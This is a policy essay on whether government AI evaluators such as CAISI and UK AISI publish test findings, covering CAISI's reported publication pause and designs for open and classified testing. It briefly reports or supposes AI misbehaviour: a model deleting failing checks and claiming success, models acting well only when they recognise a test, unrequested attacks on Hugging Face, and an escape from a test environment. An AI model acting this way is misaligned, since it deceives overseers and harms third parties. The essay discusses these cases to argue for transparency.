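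CAISI's public summaries are consistent with Khanna's complaint. The DeepSeek V4 summary covers hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics. The key findings on GLM-5.2 concern capabilities, safeguards and security, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. The June halt can't explain how the omission of propaganda findings began, because CAISI published the DeepSeek V4 evaluation in May 2026. The risk of helping attackers can't explain it either, because a propaganda score wouldn't help a hacker. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. If it has stopped running those tests, there will be no new propaganda findings to publish even if a ban on publication is lifted.

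### Evidence for voters and legislators

The democratic argument is that voters and legislators have to decide whether AI companies need stricter rules, and they can't judge well without evidence of what the models do. If only officials and companies have that evidence, they can release just the parts that suit them.

Public evidence seems to prompt legislation. Lawmakers learned of a rogue OpenAI system because the company chose to disclose the incident, which happened during testing. In July 2026, they then proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties also proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

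ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts AI testing with government crash tests, whose results officials share with the public. It also reports that critics fear the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Londoño argues that secrecy encourages suspicion whatever the government decides, because people may suspect favouritism if officials approve a model and a political grudge if they block one.

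Members of Congress can read some classified evidence but can't quote it to their constituents, who therefore can't judge whether their representatives responded sensibly. Freedom of Information requests don't always get records released. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the testing framework, and officials later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

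### Misuse and misalignment

Most dangerous-capability findings concern misuse, in which a model helps an attacker. Other findings concern misalignment, in which a model deceives or disobeys the people it works for. Londoño asks how the public will know that models "have no major misalignment issues" if the government publishes no results.

Suppose testers ask a model to repair a program, and it deletes the checks that the program fails and then reports success. If the testers publish this, customers will know to inspect the model's work, and other developers can look for the same behaviour in theirs. The usual reason for secrecy is weak here because the finding gives very little to criminals, who also want tools that do as they ask. The public benefit is large because ordinary users are most at risk and may have no other way to find out, since a deceptive model hides the evidence.

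Publishing the full test could still teach a future model what a deception test looks like, and the model might then behave well only when it recognises one. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some of their scenarios private, as ISED recommends for benchmarks in general.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment is less clear when a model hacks something on its own initiative. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the site needed real effort to fend them off. Khanna's letter cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. Such an incident is evidence about both the model's obedience and its hacking ability, and the transcript may contain an attack that a criminal could copy. Supporters of secrecy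 can therefore reply that some of the most alarming misalignment findings are also among the riskiest to publish.

Testers can often separate the two kinds of information. Let *a* be the share of tasks in which a model attempts an attack that nobody asked for, and *s* the share of those attempts that succeed. The rate of unauthorised break-ins is *a* × *s*. If *a* is 2% and *s* is 50%, a company that gives the model 1,000 tasks should expect about ten break-ins. Testers could publish *a*, describe the kinds of task that led to the attempts, and say whether the model lied about them afterwards. They could withhold the method of attack until someone had repaired the flaw. The success rate *s* measures hacking ability, so publishing it has the same risks and benefits as publishing any other hacking score.

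This won't work if the description of the task is itself dangerous. If a particular wording of an innocent request reliably led a model to attack other computers, a criminal could use it to get around the model's safeguards. Testers would have good reason to give that wording to the developer and keep it out of the public report.

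## The case for separate open and classified tracks

A third position is that defence agencies should take part in testing while a civilian body keeps an open track beside the classified one. Budd took roughly this view in his letter. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, expressed a similar view in a letter to the White House. They wanted more money and expertise for CAISI, testing at the national laboratories, and qualified third-party testers alongside government ones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

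Separate tracks are attractive because the parts of a finding that help defenders and critics (scores, general methods, limitations) mostly differ from those that help attackers (prompts, transcripts, unrepaired flaws). But someone has to decide what to withhold. If a civilian body needs a defence agency's permission for each report, it can publish openly only as long as the agency agrees. A right to publish therefore depends on who makes that decision, what test they apply, how quickly they decide, and who can appeal.

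### Open methods with secret questions

CAISI already works partly in this way. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks and on PortBench, its private test of moving software between programming languages, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders can rerun the public tests to check CAISI's scores, which gives them some reason to trust the PortBench score too. The TRAINS Taskforce, by contrast, had not disclosed its benchmarks.

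CAISI's staff choose which questions to keep private. No statute sets a test for this choice or a date for publishing the rest. Someone who wants an unclassified question set can file a Freedom of Information request, which an agency should normally answer within 20 working days, and can then go to court. Protect Democracy tried and failed to get the White House framework, which suggests that this is a weak way to challenge secrecy. The design also doesn't address cases where the score itself is sensitive.

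### A public summary with a closed annex

The most detailed rules for withholding are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers assessments that the largest developers would have to buy from licensed private verifiers, not the government's own tests, but a government body could copy the procedure:

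1. The verifier sends its full report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may cut material, or move it to a confidential annex, only as far as is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its safeguards, public safety, national security or privacy.
3. The public copy describes what kind of material is missing and why.
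4. If the US Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or Commerce's Under Secretary for AI Security thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to rule on it and may read the full report in private.

A developer that breaks the publication rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. However, the developer makes the initial redactions, and researchers and journalists can't start a dispute over them. They also can't get the full report through a Freedom of Information request, because the bill exempts it.

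In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticised a vaguer redaction clause in a framework OpenAI had proposed. She argued that such a clause needs a defined list of contents, someone to settle contested redactions, and an unredacted copy filed with a regulator. The bill provides all three for verifiers' assessments, but it provides no dispute procedure for the reports that developers write about their own models. The official who would settle the disputes may also be weak, a criticism that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes in its title. The bill was still in committee in September 2026.

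If CAISI used this design for its own findings, the annex could be classified, and a different appeals process would apply. Executive Order 13526 lets cleared people challenge a classification they think is wrong. The agency should respond within 60 days, and the final appeal goes to an interagency panel that includes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Defence officials would then help make the final decision on what the civilian body could release.

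### Release after repair

Another design controls when findings are published more than what they contain, and the timing depends on whether the maker has repaired the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes even if there is no repair. The team decides when to publish, and the maker can only ask for more time. If nobody acts, the finding is published, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a redaction stays in place until an official objects. That difference matters a great deal if the officials are too overworked to object.

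CAISI could build such a policy on its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI. That work uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, as Carvao noted in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. UK AISI has released information about its own failures in stages. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the new controls it had put in place with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

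A repair test cannot set a publication date for findings about an open-weight model or a pathogen, because nobody can patch either one. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. If a developer supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, the Act lets it postpone its report on that model until it first supplies the model without those restrictions. If the developer never does that, the report is never due. A fixed final date would close both gaps, but would sometimes mean publishing something still dangerous.

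### Access for vetted outsiders

Some proposals would widen access without opening it to everyone. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments on Executive Order 14409 from experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Theo Bearman noted that the order's benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, and proposed standards under which qualified third parties could get access to models. He also wanted agencies to be able to use the order's full window of up to 30 days, and said that longer windows can make testing more rigorous. Some outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. Joe O'Brien suggested a reserve of experts who already hold clearances, since the government can't clear new people quickly enough in a crisis.

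The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, deals with a different group of insiders. Under the order, "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies get powerful models early, but no public rule defines who qualifies. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria after taking public comment and consulting the NSA and CISA. A partner would need a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect the model, a public benefit that matched its commercial advantage, and a willingness to log its use. Liu cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, founded in 2021, as a cautionary example. It never published clear membership criteria, its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later asked for more transparency.

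Liu's memo includes periodic re-evaluation of partners but no formal appeal, though a rejected company could cite a published criterion to contest the decision. Neither Liu nor the IAPS experts propose giving researchers a right to see the government's findings, but similar criteria could determine who reads them. The terms of access would matter as much as the criteria. A researcher with a clearance could check secret work but would need permission to write about it, while one bound only by an ordinary contract might be freer to publish but would have less access.

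### Cleared assessors

Under Liu's other proposal, the NSA and the other agencies would still write the classified benchmarks, but a research centre funded by the Defense Department would run them. Such centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do secret work on long-term contracts and are typically managed by universities or nonprofits. The centre would keep full logs and report the result for each standard as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The NSA's director would then make the final decision within the order's 30-day process, and the memo provides no appeal for the developer.

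There is a precedent for having one body write a test and another run it. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* described an arrangement in which the government would create benchmarks and outside bodies would do the testing. Unlike Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, Liu's research centres take no money from those companies. But the centres do take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

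Khan doubts that the government needs outside assessors while there are only about five frontier developers. She argues that government testers could start sooner and would be closer to the classified data. But five developers can release many models, and Liu plans for 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which would take roughly 38 to 58 full-time staff. Even if Liu is right, the research centre's report would be classified, so the plan would make secret results more reliable without giving the public any of them.

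### One finding under two designs

Suppose a tester runs an unreleased model against a simulated hospital network 20 times. The model takes over the network in six of the runs, and in one of those it uses a previously unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program. The tester doesn't notice that two of the six successes depended on a password somebody had left in the network by mistake.

In the first design, CAISI follows the FRONTIER Act's redaction rules and lets vetted researchers read transcripts that leave out the flaw. The second design is Liu's plan for cleared assessors.

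| Reader | Summary and annex | Cleared assessors |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Six successes in 20, the network's limitations, and a note that CAISI withheld an unrepaired flaw | Nothing about the test |
| Vetted researcher | The public report and edited transcripts, enough to notice the password | Nothing, unless the government chooses to share the assessment |
| Cleared official | Everything, including the flaw | The verdict, method, results and limitations, with the full logs on file |

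Under the first design, an outsider could correct the result from six successes to four. Under the second, the research centre might find the mistake in its own logs, but no hospital would learn that the model could attack a network like its own. Both designs hide the flaw from attackers until someone repairs it.

### What silence gives away

Supporters of secrecy object that an open track leaks by elimination, since silence about one model suggests that it is dangerous. How much the silence reveals depends on how many harmless findings the body also withholds. Let *p* be the share of tested models that are dangerous, and suppose the body withholds every dangerous finding and a share *q* of the harmless ones. If readers know that the body tested a model, the probability that its silence means danger is

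*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If one model in ten is dangerous and the body publishes every harmless finding, *q* is zero and readers can be certain that a model with no published finding is dangerous. If the body also withholds half of the harmless findings, that probability falls to 18%, not far above the 10% that readers would have assumed without any reports. But in a set of 40 tests, this means withholding 18 harmless reports.

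A total score can also reveal how a model did on secret questions. Suppose a body reports that a model answered 58 out of 100 questions correctly, and has published 70 of the questions. Anyone with access to the model can rerun those 70, count 49 correct answers, and work out that the model got nine of the 30 secret ones right.

Treating every model alike is a simpler remedy than staying silent at random. If every report appears on the same schedule, with the same headings and a classified annex, having an annex reveals nothing. The body would have to describe redactions in standard terms, since an attacker who read that officials had cut three pages on one virus would know where to look. It can also leave secret questions out of its published totals.

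Some information would still leak, but it would mostly show that a model was capable, not how to use it. Full secrecy leaks in the same way, because outsiders can guess that a new model crossed the NSA's threshold if its developer offers it to trusted partners first. The objection is stronger in biology, where attackers can't easily test models for themselves, and a body might reasonably publish less there.

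### The pull of the classified track

People who favour openness have the opposite worry, that the open track will continue in name only while the staff, money and important results move to the classified one. The budgets offer some support for this. CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that its classified assessors would cost $30–75 million in their first year, two to five times as much. The memo also gives CAISI's small budget as a reason to spend the money elsewhere rather than use CAISI.

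Khan thinks that even with $100 million a year, CAISI would struggle to set up classified computers and hire experts, who are scarce and earn more in industry. Separate open and classified tracks would compete for the same few people.

Results could also move to the classified track. Gizmodo reported that some officials already thought Executive Order 14409 gave a new group work that CAISI was doing. Developers may prefer a tester that promises to keep its findings secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. The reports don't show that publication was the reason, but a tester that can't require access can lose the most important models and be left with those that anyone can download.

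One response is to put both tracks in a well-funded civilian body. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a proposal for an enlarged "CAISI+" in the Commerce Department with its own high-security computers. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

Another option is to protect the open track by law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House, would write CAISI's existing work into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a duty to test models would not give it the right to publish the results. A stronger law would give CAISI access to every model that the classified track tests. It would also require an unclassified report by a fixed date unless a named official explained in writing why not.

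Such a law would have to bind more than the defence agencies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If Congress took away only the Defense Department's power to block a report, the White House could still block it.

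## Did defence participation bring secrecy in the United States?

CAISI kept publishing for about eighteen months after the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories joined its TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, so their membership explains little of the later secrecy. Administration officials, at least one of them in the White House, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, a week after President Trump gave the NSA's director new powers over AI testing. A transfer of decision-making power might explain more, but the cause is hard to isolate because several other things changed in the same few months and CAISI went on to publish about some models and not others.

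### Publication before June 2026

NIST's list of CAISI releases has three entries on tests of particular models from those eighteen months. In December 2024 the institute published a test of OpenAI's o1, which it had run with UK AISI before the model's release. Its reports comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones followed in September 2025 and May 2026. The list also has work on methods from this period, including a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations and another on monitoring models after deployment.

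The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 is the best evidence that CAISI could publish findings while defence agencies sat on the taskforce. By then the agencies had been members for a year and a half, and Anthropic had already alarmed officials with Mythos. CAISI still published hacking scores for DeepSeek's model and an American competitor.

In the same month, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements would help share information, improve products and inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list public reporting as a purpose. The announcement also called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, a position that looked much less secure four weeks later. NIST has not said how many tests, if any, have taken place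 in classified environments.

Three public reports would be at most 7.5% of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST had counted by then. The list is incomplete (it omits the May agreements), but even if it missed three more model reports, 85% of the first 40 evaluations would have stayed private. The public share may be even lower, because NIST's total seems to count only tests under agreements with developers, and CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models. If so, only the o1 test belongs in the total, and the public share is one in 40.

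CAISI kept most of its results private long before the June instruction to pause, so the instruction affected an already small public output.

The record is also weaker evidence that defence participation is harmless than it first appears. CAISI had barely begun testing models when the taskforce was created, so there is no long earlier period to compare. The published reports may also be the ones in which defence agencies were least involved. NIST has never identified which of the 40 evaluations involved taskforce members. If the joint evaluations are the ones that stayed private, defence participation could have kept them secret from the start without affecting CAISI's own work. The record does rule out the idea that a few defence members make everything a civilian body does secret.

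### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) says that the administration had pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. Gizmodo reported that the earlier version gave the government 90 days to review a model. The final order allows up to 30 days.

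Section 3 of the text in the Federal Register makes three officials jointly responsible for both the classified hacking tests and the voluntary framework: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had 60 days, until 1 August. Developers in the framework would give early access to their models, and they could ask whether a model was covered and help choose the trusted partners that would get it next.

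Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, stresses that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can't avoid that decision by staying out of the framework. Early access is voluntary, but the order directs the agencies to assess models whether or not their developers take part (Breaking Defense, 2026).

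The order gives the director less control over sharing than over designation. It assigns the sharing of assessments to all three agencies, so Treasury or CISA could argue for releasing a result without contradicting the order. It also lists researchers among the recipients, which suggests that its drafters expected some results to reach people outside the companies. The NSA could still prevent a lot of sharing, because it helps write the classified tests and any document that draws on them inherits their classification. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the decision to use a "classified yardstick" at all.

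Suppose that CAISI had three draft reports that June. The first gives a model's score on the new classified hacking tests, so it would be classified in whole or in part. The second gives a score on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and made public, so the order would not change its legal status. The third covers biological questions, which are outside the order's testing provisions. The order does not mention CAISI and contains no instruction for it to withhold any of these reports.

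The Congressional Research Service observed that the order left unclear which organisations should carry out technical work such as developing the benchmarks. That would give officials an ordinary administrative reason to tell CAISI to wait.

### The instruction to pause

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. He heads a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy and is not part of the Defense Department or the NSA.

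The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in an internal fight over who would review powerful models. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the pause when asked, saying that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

The account rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the instruction itself. It contains no claim that CAISI's reports were classified, and no public document shows that they were. On the available evidence, the reports were unpublished but not classified.

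As reported, the pause was also broader than the NSA's new authority. It applied to CAISI's model reviews in general, and the concerns behind it included biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. If officials had wanted only to protect the NSA's classified hacking tests, they could have paused the hacking results alone.

### What CAISI has published since

The Associated Press's November report that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is wrong as a general statement. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report and two weeks before the order's deadline. Its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 came out six days later, and the two institutes updated it in August. NIST's list also has a later entry on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August.

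Work on methods also continued. After the October guidance on handling incidents, NIST published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November ("SI" means "super intelligence"). It is taking comments until 22 February 2027. In October, Scale AI released a benchmark, DualChem, through its partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, a sensitive field.

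NIST's list has three entries on particular models from the eighteen months before the pause and three from the six months after it. The higher rate could be a sign that CAISI became more open, but it also partly reflects how often Chinese companies released something worth testing, since all three later entries concern Chinese models.

The GLM-5.2 report makes the pause hardest to explain. Its appendix gives hacking scores for named American models, including ExploitBench results and scores on a set of difficult hacking challenges, of which Mythos Preview solved 65.6% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI published these scores a few weeks after officials reportedly stopped the reports amid concern about models like Mythos. If officials had thought such scores too dangerous to release, they would presumably have removed them.

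The text of the Kimi K3 report discloses somewhat less. UK AISI and CAISI refer to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group, which on average reached step 28.5 of the 32-step simulated attack. They add that the two best models completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts, without naming them. That could reflect a new caution about American products or just the habits of two institutes writing together.

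What NIST's list doesn't have after June is a report devoted to an American model. But it has had none since the o1 test in December 2024. Suppose CAISI published such reports at random times, at the rate of one in the 18.6 months between the creation of the taskforce and the pause. In the 5.9 months from 9 June to early December, the expected number would be 5.9 / 18.6 ≈ 0.32, and the chance of seeing none would be

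e^(−0.32) ≈ 73%.

A rate based on one report is very rough. Still, CAISI's silence about American models since June would not be surprising even if nobody had ordered it. The case that officials interfered therefore depends much more on the Journal's sources than on any visible change in CAISI's publishing pattern.

Several explanations could reconcile those sources with the later reports. The pause may have covered only American models, officials may have lifted it in July, or they may have approved the reports on Chinese models as exceptions. Exceptions would have been easy to justify, because CAISI doesn't need Z.ai's permission to publish and the GLM-5.2 report showed American models well ahead in hacking.

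### The unpublished framework

The secrecy around the voluntary framework is much better documented. Officials reportedly finished it by 1 August but did not release it. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues for a quick answer because new models were already going through the review, so the value of the records "is measured in weeks". Congress also faced a deadline, because the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, called GOLD EAGLE, depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, according to a motion by Protect Democracy (2026).

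Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists four defendants, none of them a defence agency: the National Cyber Director's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

The government first responded with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government refused those as well. It withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*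 (2026).

The framework turned out to be a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged internal material, such as legal advice and discussions that come before a decision.

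This is the clearest claim of classification in the episode, but it concerns the rules for reviewing models and doesn't show whether CAISI's reports are classified. The classification may well have a defence origin, since a framework for "covered" models might describe the NSA's threshold. The government says it can't separate out any part for release, but the seven pages probably also contain material that wouldn't help a hacker, such as how a company applies and what confidentiality terms it accepts. Exemption 5 is also an odd fit for a finished document, because its protection for internal deliberations is meant for the stage before a decision.

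ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, calls for the framework to be published but says there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

Members of Congress asked more directly about CAISI. Letters from Budd, from Khanna, and from Cantwell and Rounds show bipartisan concern about the arrangement, but a letter can't compel an answer. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISI in November, it got a general statement about the president's plans.

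The Associated Press's account of CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office rests on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared for CAISI's independence, but others argued that a closer relationship with the president could bring it prominence and money. The new arrangement can't have caused the pause, which came months earlier, but it is consistent with the Journal's account of who had been giving CAISI instructions.

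### Unreleased models

The strongest claim about the NSA's power came in December, when VandeHei reported in Axios that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to a secret regulatory regime.

If this is accurate, the government has been blocking or delaying models even though the order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing. A company could have given in to an informal request, which may be hard to refuse when the agency making it both tests and buys the company's products. Officials could also have used a different power, as they did in June when they invoked export law against Anthropic. VandeHei may be counting that case among the several.

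The report names no model that the government rejected, gives no dates or sources for the claim, and attributes the decisions to "the administration" without saying whether the NSA made them. It supports the view that the NSA has more influence than its public role suggests, but it doesn't connect the agency to the pause in CAISI's reports.

It does describe a kind of secrecy that affects more than test results. When a testing body withholds a score, outsiders still know the model exists and can try it themselves. When officials hold back an unreleased model, outsiders can't distinguish it from one the company abandoned or finished late, and they have no score or decision to challenge.

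VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. CAISI was evidently still receiving very sensitive information after June. But the companies, the NSA and CAISI all had reasons to stay quiet, so we can't tell from this episode whose wishes led to the secrecy.

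### Weighing the explanations

Defence membership of TRAINS is the weakest explanation for the pause, because CAISI published for eighteen months while it was in place. Membership might have contributed indirectly if the NSA used its seat on the taskforce to learn CAISI's methods and then argued that it should take over the work, but no source reports this. The president could also have given the NSA the work without the taskforce.

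The NSA's new authority fits the timing far better. The reported pause came within a week of the order, and officials tied it to the order's implementation. They may plausibly have told CAISI to stop until they had settled who would speak publicly about which tests. But the pause covered more than hacking, a White House official was among those who ordered it, and CAISI was publishing hacking scores again before the agencies' deadline. The NSA's authority is a plausible reason for withholding results from the classified tests, but a poor one for withholding everything else.

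White House politics is the explanation with the best direct evidence. The Journal named Cairncross and described a struggle over control, and White House offices also withheld the framework. This shows who acted, but not why. Cairncross could have been protecting his own office's position, responding to a real security concern, or passing on a request from the NSA, so calling the pause political doesn't rule out a defence role behind it.

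Alarm at Mythos probably led to the order. Ropes & Gray and other lawyers treated the order as a response to the new generation of hacking-capable models, and the timing supports that reading. The alarm explains CAISI's publication record less well, because CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 report after officials knew about Mythos and published scores for Mythos itself in July.

Company interests, backed by the confidentiality terms in the agreements, probably account for the much longer silence about American models. There is less reason to think that the companies wanted the June pause, because OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened a week before. That call is evidence against an attempt to sideline the centre, but a company could still want a well-funded CAISI that kept its results private.

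CAISI was also weak. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer put it at about $15 million. Its director was dismissed in April within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. These problems could delay a report, but they wouldn't lead anyone to order CAISI to stop publishing, and it still managed two substantial assessments in July. They more likely had an indirect effect, because a centre with few staff and no settled leadership is easy to overrule, and officials who wanted hacking ability tested would naturally turn to the NSA, which VandeHei considers the only federal agency equipped for the job.

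Most of these explanations are compatible. A reasonable reconstruction is that Mythos alarmed the administration, the order moved the most sensitive hacking tests towards the NSA, and White House officials used the transition to take control of what CAISI said in public. Company agreements had already kept most results private. On this account, defence agencies didn't bring secrecy by taking part in civilian testing, but giving one of them authority over a classified process probably added to the secrecy. How much it added is unknown, and the link between that authority and CAISI's paused reports is an inference.

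Several documents that the government already holds could settle the question:

| Evidence | Would point to the NSA's authority | Would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The June instruction | It cites the classified tests or an NSA request, and covers only hacking | It covers biology or propaganda too, or requires White House approval of all reports |
| Markings on the paused drafts | Classification markings that trace back to an NSA source | No markings, or markings for company secrets |
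| Drafting history | Finished reports stopped after NSA review | Reports stopped before the NSA saw them, or staff never finished them |
| The statute cited under Exemption 3 | The law protecting information about the NSA's activities | A law protecting information that companies share |

A developer could provide some of the missing evidence without waiting for a court or Congress. OpenAI, for example, could give CAISI written permission to publish a full assessment of one of its models, so that company confidentiality could not explain a failure to publish. If CAISI then published the biological results but withheld the hacking results, the likeliest reason would be the NSA's authority. If it had finished both and published neither, it would be reasonable to suspect the White House of blocking them.

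## How other countries combine defence participation and publication

The American record can't show how much the NSA's new authority contributed to CAISI's reported pause, but other countries combine civilian testing and defence expertise to different degrees. Britain is the closest comparison, because UK AISI tests many of the same models as CAISI and works with a defence laboratory and a signals intelligence agency. It still publishes hacking results for named American models, most recently in December 2026.

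### Britain's defence links

Intelligence officials advised the government taskforce that became UK AISI. In 2023 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, joined its advisory board, BusinessCloud reported. GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency and the nearest equivalent of the NSA, although it answers to the Foreign Secretary, not the Ministry of Defence. It also includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which gives security advice to businesses and the public.

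The link with the Ministry of Defence became prominent in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute's staff "collaborate closely" with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's science organisation, to assess AI models' scientific abilities that could be used for good or harm. He also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

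People disagreed about what the new name meant. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence. Kyle didn't specify what Dstl would supply or mention it having any power over the institute's reports. A later government document, the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, is equally general. It says the NCSC and "defence science agencies" work closely with UK AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats.

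In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont held the post for about eleven months. In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was going back to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, would replace him. A director has far more influence over publication than a taskforce member does, so if people from intelligence agencies make an institute more secretive, the effect should have shown in those eleven months.

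UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, until the government announced in July 2026 that it would abolish the department. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

For its first two years, UK AISI kept most of its results private. In December 2025 it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". By then it had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its blog up to that month name only five as the subject of an evaluation: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. More than 80% of the tested models therefore had no evaluation post of their own, a proportion close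 to CAISI's.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, gave the public much more, but mostly as aggregate results. The institute said it wanted to show general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and said it was withholding details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also kept its two main science question sets private, each with more than 280 questions on biology or chemistry.

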